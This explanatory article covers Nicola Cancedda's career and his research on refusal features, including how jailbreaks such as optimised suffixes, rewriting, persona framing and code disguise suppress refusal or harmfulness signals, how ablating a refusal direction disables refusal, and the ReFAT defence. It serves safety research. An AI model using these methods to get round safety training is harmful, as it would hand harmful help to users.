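# Nicola Cancedda's research on refusal features and the internal mechanisms of language models

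## Nicola Cancedda's career and the ideas behind his safety research

Nicola Cancedda is a research scientist and manager in London at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), part of Meta. He works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. In recent years he has studied what happens inside these models when they produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Lei Yu, Cancedda and two other researchers argue that attacks on these refusals work by suppressing a single "refusal feature" inside the model, and they based a training method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), on that claim. Cancedda also wrote a 2024 paper alone on the internal signals that let a model discard unneeded attention.

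Nicola Cancedda's current post is listed on his undated Meta AI staff page. The newest paper on that page dates from August 2024, but *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) also places him at Meta, under FAIR, in a version dated 24 February 2026. The staff page describes him as an alumnus of the University of Rome "La Sapienza" who has held research and management positions at Xerox, Microsoft and Meta, but it doesn't date the moves.

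### Text kernels and machine translation at Xerox

The site CSAuthors lists 59 papers by Nicola Cancedda from 1995 to 2025. His papers from the 2000s deal mostly with text classification and machine translation, and several list the address of Xerox Research Centre Europe in Meylan, France.

Cancedda's early work at Xerox concerned kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are. A classifier can use these scores to separate categories without computing every feature of every item. In *Word-Sequence Kernels*, Cancedda, Gaussier and colleagues (2003) scored two documents by the sequences of words they share, including sequences with other words in between. Each pair of matching occurrences adds λ^(a+b) to the score, where a and b are the lengths of the stretches that the sequence spans in the two documents and λ is a decay factor of at most 1, so a match with wide gaps counts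 for less. Other researchers had already had good results with sequences of single characters, which was puzzling because characters carry almost no meaning. Cancedda and colleagues suspected that the useful character sequences were rough versions of word stems. They took 15,000 three-character features from a trained classifier and compared each feature's weight in the classifier's decisions with its resemblance to a stem. About 92% of the heavily weighted features scored high on resemblance, against 73% of the others. For five-character features the gap was wider, 90% against 46%. The classifier was tiny by present standards, but Cancedda's later work also tries to explain a system's success by examining what it relies on internally.

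Cancedda then worked on machine translation. Statistical systems of the time learned pairs of matching phrases from large collections of existing translations. The words of a phrase had to be adjacent, which caused trouble with French negation, where "ne" and "pas" stand on either side of the verb, and with English verbs such as "switch … off". Simard, Cancedda and colleagues (2005), in *Translating with non-contiguous phrases*, allowed phrases to contain gaps, which the system filled with words from other phrases as it assembled the sentence. On 500 sentences from the Canadian parliament, their best version scored 0.355 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 0.332 for an older word-based system. Gaps helped with one of the two methods the researchers used to match up the words of the two languages beforehand, but with the other they lowered the score from 0.336 to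 0.328.

According to the University of Southampton, Cancedda coordinated SMART, an EU-funded translation and information-retrieval project, from October 2006 to September 2009. One aim was to have a translation system estimate its own reliability. In *The world* (2010), an article that ICT Results supplied to the science news site PhysOrg, Cancedda called this essential because "software providing inaccurate translations is worse than no translation". He said a translator who has to read and correct bad suggestions would do better with a dictionary.

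In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (2009), Specia, Cancedda and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the score that a professional translator would give a machine-translated sentence. The model used up to 84 features. Some were "black-box" features, such as sentence length, which require only the source sentence, its translation and ordinary text collections. The other 54 were "glass-box" features from inside the translation system, such as the share of candidate translations it discarded during its search. The predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the human scores, compared with 0.38 for Meteor, a standard measure that compares a translation with a correct human one. Adding the glass-box features reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.690 on a four-point scale. Specia and colleagues concluded that simpler features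 could provide much the same information.

The bibliography lists few publications after 2014 but picks up again in 2022 with work on entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. The oldest paper on the Meta page is from May 2022, which suggests that Cancedda had joined the company by then.

### Toolformer

The best-known idea from Cancedda's early period at Meta is a way to train a language model to use other software. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from the fact that language models at the time could write fluent prose but failed at arithmetic and had no access to the current date. Cancedda wrote the February 2023 preprint with seven co-authors, and Eric Hambro joined as a ninth author for the version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

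The method turns ordinary text into training data in four steps. First, the researchers show the model a few examples of tool calls and have it propose its own at many points in a large body of web text. For instance, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the model might insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before "29%". Second, a program runs all the proposed calls and collects the results.

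The third step discards the useless calls without anyone having to label which ones are helpful. For each call, the researchers compute a loss that measures how well the model predicts the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original text. The loss is a weighted sum of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model is given both the call and its result, and L⁻ the lower of the losses with no call and with the call but no result. The researchers keep a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ reaches a set threshold. They include the loss for a call without its result because the wording of a question can itself give away what comes next, and the filter should credit a call only for the help its result provides.

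Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on the same text with the surviving calls added. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the surrounding software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

Schick and colleagues applied this to GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine and a translation system. On three sets of mathematical word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4, 29.4 and 44.0 per cent. The original GPT-3, about 25 times as large, scored 14.0, 10.0 and 19.8. Most of the gain came from the calculator, since the same fine-tuned model scored only 14.8, 6.3 and 15.0 with its tools switched off. Search helped less. On three question-answering tests, Toolformer beat other models of its size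 but stayed behind GPT-3, partly because it could not reformulate a query that had returned nothing useful. It also could not feed the output of one tool into another. The filter was inefficient too, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### The turn to interpretability

Toolformer changes what a model does without examining how the model does it. Several of Cancedda's papers from 2024 onwards address the "how" through interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. He explained his motive in the abstract of a talk that the University of Cambridge (2024) hosted on 26 November of that year, writing that language models have become a dinner-table topic, "yet we do not really understand how they work". The talk was to cover the training method against jailbreaks, which came out of studying models' internal activations,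 and explorations that had unexpectedly led to an explanation of "attention sinking".

According to his Meta page, Cancedda studies how models realise complex behaviours in order to make the models "safer and more efficient". The list in his biography for the Cambridge talk also includes "more capable", so safety is one of several aims. Neither text includes his views on AI governance, timelines for advanced AI or catastrophic risk.

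A paper first posted in October 2025 applies this approach to reasoning errors. Models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, which is called chain of thought, and Zhao and colleagues tried to detect wrong steps from the computation that produced them. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced some of its components with transcoders, substitutes that imitate a component while using only a few interpretable features at a time. For each step they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the output, and trained a classifier on properties of the graph such as its density and the strength of its active features. They then measured how often the classifier ranked a random wrong step as more suspect than a random correct one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. It scored 92.47 on arithmetic, 75.87 on Boolean logic and 70.17 on GSM8K, a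 set of school mathematics problems; the best competing methods reached 76.45, 58.81 and 62.55. The error patterns differed between domains, and a classifier trained on arithmetic fell to 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best competitor. In one case the model had multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and when Zhao and colleagues set a single feature associated with multiplication to zero, it went on to the right answer, 147. Internal information made a large difference here, although it had added next to nothing in the translation work of 2009. The classifier is still not a practical error detector, because to catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps on GSM8K it would also have to flag about 80 per cent of the correct ones, and Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for routine use.

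### How a model represents a request, and how it refuses one

The work on refusals depends on a few facts about the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Punctuation marks are also tokens, as are the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often has several thousand entries.

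These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information between positions, so the vector at "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. This part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to copy from. The feedforward part processes each position separately.

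Each part adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. If x is the vector for a token as it enters a layer, the attention part computes a vector a and adds it, the feedforward part reads x + a and adds a further vector f, and the next layer receives x + a + f. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because information can travel between layers only through this stream, a researcher who records it at a middle layer captures what the model has computed so far. The recorded values are called activations, and they change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

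The several thousand numbers in a snapshot are unreadable on their own, so much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that models encode many properties, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request, as directions in the space of activations. These directions are also called linear features. If d is a vector of length 1 along a direction, the product d · x measures how far the activation x extends along it. One simple way to find a candidate direction is to subtract the average activation on inputs that lack a property from the average on inputs that have it. The refusal feature is a direction of this kind.

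If a researcher finds that d · x is high whenever the property is present, this shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. To test whether the direction has a causal role, the researcher must add d to the residual stream or remove it while the model runs, and see whether the behaviour changes. This is stronger evidence, though the edit may also disturb other things that the model encodes along the same direction.

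After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. A refusal is typically a short reply that declines the request and may give a reason. Safety fine-tuning makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples, but it does not reliably remove the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

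A jailbreak is an input altered so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. It may wrap the request in a role-play story or end it with apparent gibberish that a search program has optimised to make the model comply. Researchers compare attacks and defences by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by classifier models. The rate depends on the requests, the effort put into each attack and which answers the classifier labels harmful, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. ASR also does not measure whether a defence makes the model less useful, since a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero.

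## The claim that jailbreaks suppress a refusal feature

Jailbreaks range from gibberish suffixes to role-play stories. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Do, Hambardzumyan and Cancedda (2024) argued that these attacks "share a universal mechanism" inside the model. On their account, every attack suppresses one feature in the residual stream that the model relies on when it refuses. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the weaker claim that "most existing" attacks work this way. A single type of attack that works differently would refute the first claim but not the second.

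The argument that jailbreaks suppress a refusal feature has three premises: successful attacks move a model's activations in the opposite direction to the feature, restoring the feature makes the attacks fail, and removing it weakens refusal about as much as any disturbance of the same size could.

### The refusal feature and its ablation

Andy Arditi and colleagues described the refusal feature in 2024, when they reported that a single direction governed refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing that direction from the residual stream made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

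Yu and colleagues computed the feature from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. For each one they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn, which they treat as the point where the model settles on refusing or complying. If h is that activation at a given layer, the refusal feature r at that layer is

r = (average of h over harmful instructions) − (average of h over harmless instructions)

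Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1, so that r̂ · h measures how far an activation extends along the feature. Refusal feature ablation (RFA) replaces h with

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + m r̂

where m is the average of r̂ · h over the harmless instructions. The middle term deletes whatever the activation has along the feature, and the last term puts in the amount that a harmless request typically has.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0) and m is 1. If a harmful request has the activation (5, 2), removing its component along the feature gives (0, 2), and adding the harmless amount, m, gives (1, 2). The second number, which might encode the topic of the request, doesn't change.

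Arditi and colleagues stopped at the equivalent of (0, 2). Yu and colleagues added the last step because activations for harmless requests in Llama-3-8B are not near zero on this line. Activations at zero would therefore be rare in normal use, and setting them there might make the model work badly or even keep refusing. In small early trials, zeroing alone noticeably degraded performance. Activations for harmless requests are closer to zero in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Arditi and colleagues used, which may be why they reported no such damage.

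### Attacks move activations against the feature

To test the first premise, Yu and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used four types of attack on the chat models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. One uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, one has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, one evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and one inserts the request into handwritten templates. The researchers kept only the prompts that succeeded. For each attack and layer, they then computed the average shift, which is the mean activation on the altered requests minus the mean on the originals.

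If attacks suppress the refusal feature, the shift should point along −r. Yu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. All four attacks scored well above a baseline in all but the earliest layers of all three models. To account for the similarity that any two averages of real activations would have, the baseline replaced the refusal feature with the difference between two random halves of the pooled harmful and harmless prompts.

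In the charts of the conference version, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), the cosine between the shift and the refusal feature reaches about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma. These values are high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But the fraction of the shift's squared length that lies along the feature is the square of the cosine, which is only 25% for a cosine of 0.5 and 64% for 0.8. Some of the remainder must reflect harmless differences, since the altered prompts are longer and use other words. Some could also belong to a second way of defeating refusal, and the cosine cannot distinguish between the two.

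Yu and colleagues also present two-dimensional plots in which the attack prompts move from the harmful cluster towards the harmless one. The researchers chose the two axes using only the harmful and harmless prompts, so the plots leave out most movement in other directions and make the match look closer than the cosines do. A comparison with failed attacks would have been more useful. If failed attacks shifted the activations just as far against the feature, the shift could not explain why the others succeeded.

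### Restoring the feature

The evidence for the second premise comes from an intervention in which Yu and colleagues reran the successful attack prompts while holding the refusal feature at a fixed value. They used the RFA formula but replaced m with the average of r̂ · h over the original harmful requests. In the toy case that average is 4, so if an attack had moved a request to (2, 3), the model would continue from (4, 3). Yu and colleagues report that this "effectively disables all attacks" in all three models.

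A broken model would also stop giving harmful answers, so the researchers checked the restored models' general abilities on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which grades written answers to everyday tasks.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 7.24 | 7.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 58.1 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
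| Gemma-7B | 52.0 | 51.8 | 6.60 | 6.74 |

This experiment is the best evidence in the paper. If an attack had left the feature at its usual level for harmful requests, restoring it would have changed little and the attack would still have worked. But the experiment doesn't distinguish an attack that acts directly on the feature from one that disguises the harm at an earlier stage and so lowers the feature indirectly. Restoring the feature supplies the missing signal in both cases, and a strong enough signal produces a refusal whatever caused the drop. Arditi and colleagues had already found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

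For the same reason, it would be good to know whether the restored models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yu and colleagues checked these models only on MMLU and MT-Bench, which would not reveal this kind of over-refusal because neither concentrates on borderline requests. The restored models do not refuse everything, since they would then have done badly on MT-Bench. Yu and colleagues did use XSTest, a set of borderline requests, to evaluate the models they trained later.

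### The comparison with a worst case

The third premise matters mainly for training. Adversarial training works best when it uses the most damaging disturbance, but finding that disturbance usually requires a search that takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues argued that RFA approximates that disturbance without a search, which is why they trained models under RFA.

They took the HarmBench requests that each model refused and scored how strongly the model favoured a refusal over a compliant answer. They ran each request 100 times, each time adding a different vector of length 1 to the residual stream. One vector was a refusal feature and the other 99 were random. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top of the 100 for how much they lowered the score.

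Beating 99 random vectors shows only that the feature matters much more than noise, which few would doubt. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to every direction that matters for refusal, so most of the 99 would hardly affect the answer. A more informative comparison would have been with a vector optimised by gradient search to weaken refusal, since RFA is supposed to replace that search.

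The printed formulas also don't match the argument. Yu and colleagues describe their safety score as a log likelihood ratio, which would be log p(refusal) − log p(compliance) and would rise as refusal became more likely. Their formula instead divides log p(refusal) by log p(compliance). Because log probabilities are negative, this score falls as refusal becomes more likely. With log p(compliance) at −40, raising log p(refusal) from −10 to −5 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.125. The formula for the ranking also adds the refusal feature to the activations, although the argument requires subtracting it.

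Together the two slips give the expected ranking for the wrong reason. Adding the feature strengthens refusal, which lowers the faulty score and makes the feature appear to be the most damaging vector. If the experiment followed the formulas as printed, it measured how well the feature promotes refusal. If the code used the correct score and subtracted the feature, the result supports Yu and colleagues' interpretation. The preprint and the conference version contain the same formulas, so the text alone doesn't show which procedure was used.

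### Recognising harm and refusing

All three premises assume that the refusal feature is one thing. Yu and colleagues define it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, call it a predictor of harmfulness, and describe attacks as making requests "seemingly less dangerous". But this difference can mix two things, because when a request is harmful, the model may register the harm and is also about to refuse.

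Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. (The first author is not the Zhao of the reasoning study described earlier.) They found it at the end of the user's instruction, whereas Arditi and colleagues had taken the refusal direction from the marker tokens between the instruction and the reply. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request. According to their summary on the forum LessWrong, a model may also internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the result as showing that models may still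 register harm when a jailbreak has stopped them from refusing.

The choice of prompts matters as well as the choice of token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still computes a difference of means in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse. This targets refusal more directly than comparing harmful and harmless requests. Two papers can therefore use the term "the refusal direction" for somewhat different measurements.

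Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the distinction to examine jailbreaks, which makes their study the most direct test of the suppression claim. They computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured how far successful attack prompts extended along each. In layer 27 of Llama, three types of attack produced three patterns:

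- Persona framing, which asks the model to play a character, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active.
- Rewriting by a second language model suppressed the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal remained active.
- Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both signals.

The rewriting attack is one of the four that Yu and colleagues tested. If their feature mainly measures refusal, this attack is an exception to the universal mechanism, because it succeeds while refusal is active. If their feature mainly measures harmfulness, the rewriting attack fits the claim but persona framing does not. Chua and colleagues are also inconsistent, writing in their abstract that attacks suppress one direction or the other, but in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress refusal. Their plot of the rewriting attack contradicts the second statement.

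Differences between layers partly reconcile these results. The two directions are most alike around layer 12 of Llama and nearly perpendicular by layer 27, so a single feature in the middle of the network could capture a drop in either signal. Chua and colleagues also chose to look where the directions differ most. Their plots show where activations lie, but determining which signal an attack depends on would require restoring each one separately.

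Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness and refusal signals during the model's reply, at the token where the signals peaked for each type of prompt. Under persona framing and rewriting, both signals returned to about the level of ordinary harmful answers. Under the code disguise, they returned more weakly. One would not expect this recovery from the refusal feature alone. An attack can thus keep the model from detecting harm in a request while the model still detects harm in its own answer, but by then it has begun to comply. Chua and colleagues then trained models so that both signals rise together on harmful inputs, before and during the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. This fits their account, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could explain some of the drop.

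### One direction or several

Even apart from harmfulness, refusal may have more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) listed Yu and colleagues' account of jailbreaks among the assumptions that needed further examination. A difference of means can return only one direction per layer and token, so they used gradient descent to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should lead the model to answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

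They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and the weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension than smaller models did.

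The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions may not represent separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the model's activations in later layers also extended less along another that was perpendicular to it. They therefore set a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still influenced refusal far more than random vectors did. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the effect grew as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Each further direction was weaker than the last, which suggests that there are only a few.

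Wollschläger and colleagues optimised prompt suffixes to suppress one of these independent directions, which jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker can therefore influence a direction other than the usual refusal feature through text alone. The researchers targeted that direction deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks exploit it. They also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, generated with the difference of means, and that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

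Their comparison also suggests that the difference of means carries something besides refusal. Removing the difference of means lowered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction found by gradient search lowered it only to 56.7. MMLU and MT-Bench, the tests that Yu and colleagues used, could easily miss this kind of side effect.

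Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, also found evidence of backup refusal-related features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which stay inactive until earlier features are suppressed. Researchers who remove one feature and check the output may therefore underestimate how many the model has.

A single direction can control refusal well even though different kinds of refusal have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, from refusing hate speech to refusing requests that lacked necessary information or asked for something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so they were clearly related but far from identical. Adding any of the 11 still had much the same effect,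 making Gemma refuse 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction, with some stressing illegality and others the limits of a machine.

At these strengths the models refused almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. The researchers had chosen the test prompts so that each model began by refusing half of the requests it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. The exceptions were Llama-3-8B, where the direction for incomplete requests raised these rates to 65% and 70%, and Qwen-7B, where the corresponding direction left them at 50% and 47%. No direction made any of the three models much better at distinguishing which requests to refuse. This adds to the doubt about the restoration experiment, because a push towards refusal can change the answer without improving how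 the model judges the request.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a few active components. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of components, and each also had others specific to its topic or style. Vectors rebuilt from the refusal components alone had cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

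A shared core would make a difference of means an effective control for refusal and a plausible target for many attacks, but not the whole mechanism. This supports the milder version of Yu and colleagues' claim. In three small models, four types of attack lowered a signal close to the refusal feature, and keeping that signal high stopped them. The universal version looks too strong, because persona framing and rewriting affect harmfulness and refusal in opposite ways, and a suffix can target an independent direction. Researchers could find out which signal each type of attack depends on by restoring harmfulness and refusal separately and seeing which makes the attack fail.

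## Refusal Feature Adversarial Training: method and results

If most jailbreaks suppress a signal close to the refusal feature, a developer can suppress that signal during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues built ReFAT on this idea. Most developers of language models had not used adversarial training because it took too much compute, and Yu and colleagues presented ReFAT as a form of it that takes little.

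### Why adversarial training is costly

In each step of adversarial training, developers search for the most damaging disturbance and then adjust the model's parameters to withstand it. If x is a request, y the desired answer, δ a disturbance from a permitted set T, θ the parameters and L the loss, training looks for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in T of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

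The inner maximum is the hard part to compute when the disturbance has to be text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes, and an attacker cannot move gradually from one to another. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search described earlier, takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one attack.

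Reusing attacks can save effort. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of that name, proposed a method called R2D2. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves eight at a time with five rounds of GCG. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, the rewriting attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests when they tested it in the chat format that users see.

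Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its tokens, rather than the text. Because vectors can change by tiny amounts, ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging perturbation within a small radius of each embedding. The model then learns to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation, while ordinary conversations in the training data keep it useful. By their count, a full R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much computation as a CAT run. Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs a similar search in the residual stream, partway through the network. Both methods still require a search for every example.

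### The ReFAT training loop

ReFAT replaces the search with refusal feature ablation. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a chat model as follows:

1. Every four training steps, they run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recompute the refusal feature at each layer. The parameters keep changing, so an old feature would soon be out of date.
2. When the model processes a harmful request, they remove the feature with probability 0.5. They do this in layers 8 to 32 of Llama and Mistral and 7 to 28 of Gemma, roughly the last three quarters of each network.
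3. They train the model to refuse the harmful request whether or not the feature is present.
4. They train it to answer harmless requests helpfully and leave its activations alone while it does so.

If P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer y, and E stands for an average over training examples, the loss is

L(θ) = − p · E_harmful[log P(y | x, feature removed)] − (1 − p) · E_harmful[log P(y | x)] − E_harmless[log P(y | x)]

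with p = 0.5. For harmful requests y is a refusal, and for harmless ones it is a helpful answer. Setting p to 0 gives plain refusal training. Setting it to 1 would mean that the model never practised refusing in its normal state. Yu and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 best balanced safety on plain requests against safety on altered ones.

During training, ReFAT skips the last step of the RFA formula, which adds back the harmless amount, because it slowed training and helped little. The description of the removal is ambiguous, so anyone who reimplements ReFAT has to choose between two versions. The text describes removing the refusal direction, but the printed loss and the pseudocode subtract the whole feature vector r from each activation. In the earlier toy example, where r was (3, 0), removing the direction moves a request at (5, 2) to (0, 2), while subtracting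 r moves it to (2, 2).

ReFAT removes the refusal feature only during training. Afterwards the model runs as usual, so the defence adds no computation in use, unlike methods that steer a model's activations each time it answers.

### Results on three models from 2024

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 borderline but harmless ones from XSTest. They tested on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar set. Three models classified the answers, and the ASR is the average of their results. The three chat models were small open models of the time, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models of late 2026.

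| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | RFA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 |
| + refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 |
| + R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 64.4 |
| + CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| + LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 |
| + ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 58.9 |
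| + refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| + R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 | 57.2 |
| + CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| + ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 52.0 |
| + refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 52.4 |
| + CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| + ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 18.8 | 52.4 |

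The middle four columns give the ASR in per cent (lower is better), and the last gives the MMLU score (higher is better).

ReFAT's lead is widest against RFA, but this is the least surprising result because RFA is almost exactly the disturbance used in training. R2D2 likewise protected best against GCG, the attack used in its own training. RFA also requires access to the model's internals. The PAIR results are better evidence for ReFAT, because it had the lowest PAIR score on all three models even though its training included no rewritten prompts.

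On Llama, CAT and LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG, and every other method, including plain refusal training, did better when there was no attack. The two attacks left out of the table, the genetic algorithm and the handwritten templates, succeeded against the original Llama only 2.07% and 7.13% of the time, below the 10.4% rate with no attack, so there was little to defend against. On Mistral, the genetic algorithm still succeeded 28.5% of the time after ReFAT, down from 77.4%, and R2D2 did slightly better with 27.4%. ReFAT had the lowest average success rate over the four prompt attacks on each model, with 7.8% on Llama against 9.0% for LAT, 18.4% on Mistral against 27.0% for CAT, and 9.2% on Gemma against 12.0% for CAT.

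The comparison has weak points. Yu and colleagues searched for good settings for ReFAT but ran CAT and R2D2 with their published defaults because, they say, small changes to those defaults often made the methods much worse. For LAT they used a Llama model released by other researchers, and they could not get R2D2 to train stably on Gemma. They also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the gap between 13.3 and 11.8 against GCG on Llama may be due to chance.

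ReFAT largely preserved the models' usefulness. Compliance with 100 further XSTest requests went from 97.2 to 97.6% on Llama, from 92.4 to 88.4% on Mistral and from 89.2 to 88.7% on Gemma. R2D2 reduced Mistral's compliance to 80.0%. These figures may be too high for all the retrained models, because the training data included examples from the same collection. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which a model should refuse, and the ReFAT models refused at most six.

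### What ReFAT saves

Yu and colleagues counted the forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and backward passes, which compute how to adjust the parameters, in each training step. ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, CAT and LAT each take 11 forward and 11 backward, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward and 6 backward. ReFAT's extra half pass appears to come from recomputing the refusal feature, which uses 64 requests every four steps, an average of 16 per step, or half the batch size of 32. Gemma was trained in batches of 8, so by the same calculation it would need 3 forward passes per step, but the paper lists 1.5 for Gemma too.

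"Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training" concludes that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT. That ratio holds only for forward passes (2,566 / 1.5, or about 1,711). For all passes, it is about 1,029 (2,572 / 2.5). The paper also claims a tenfold saving over CAT and LAT, but the ratio is 8.8 when all passes are counted. ReFAT needs far fewer passes than R2D2 on either count, but CAT had already achieved most of that reduction.

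### Failures and risks

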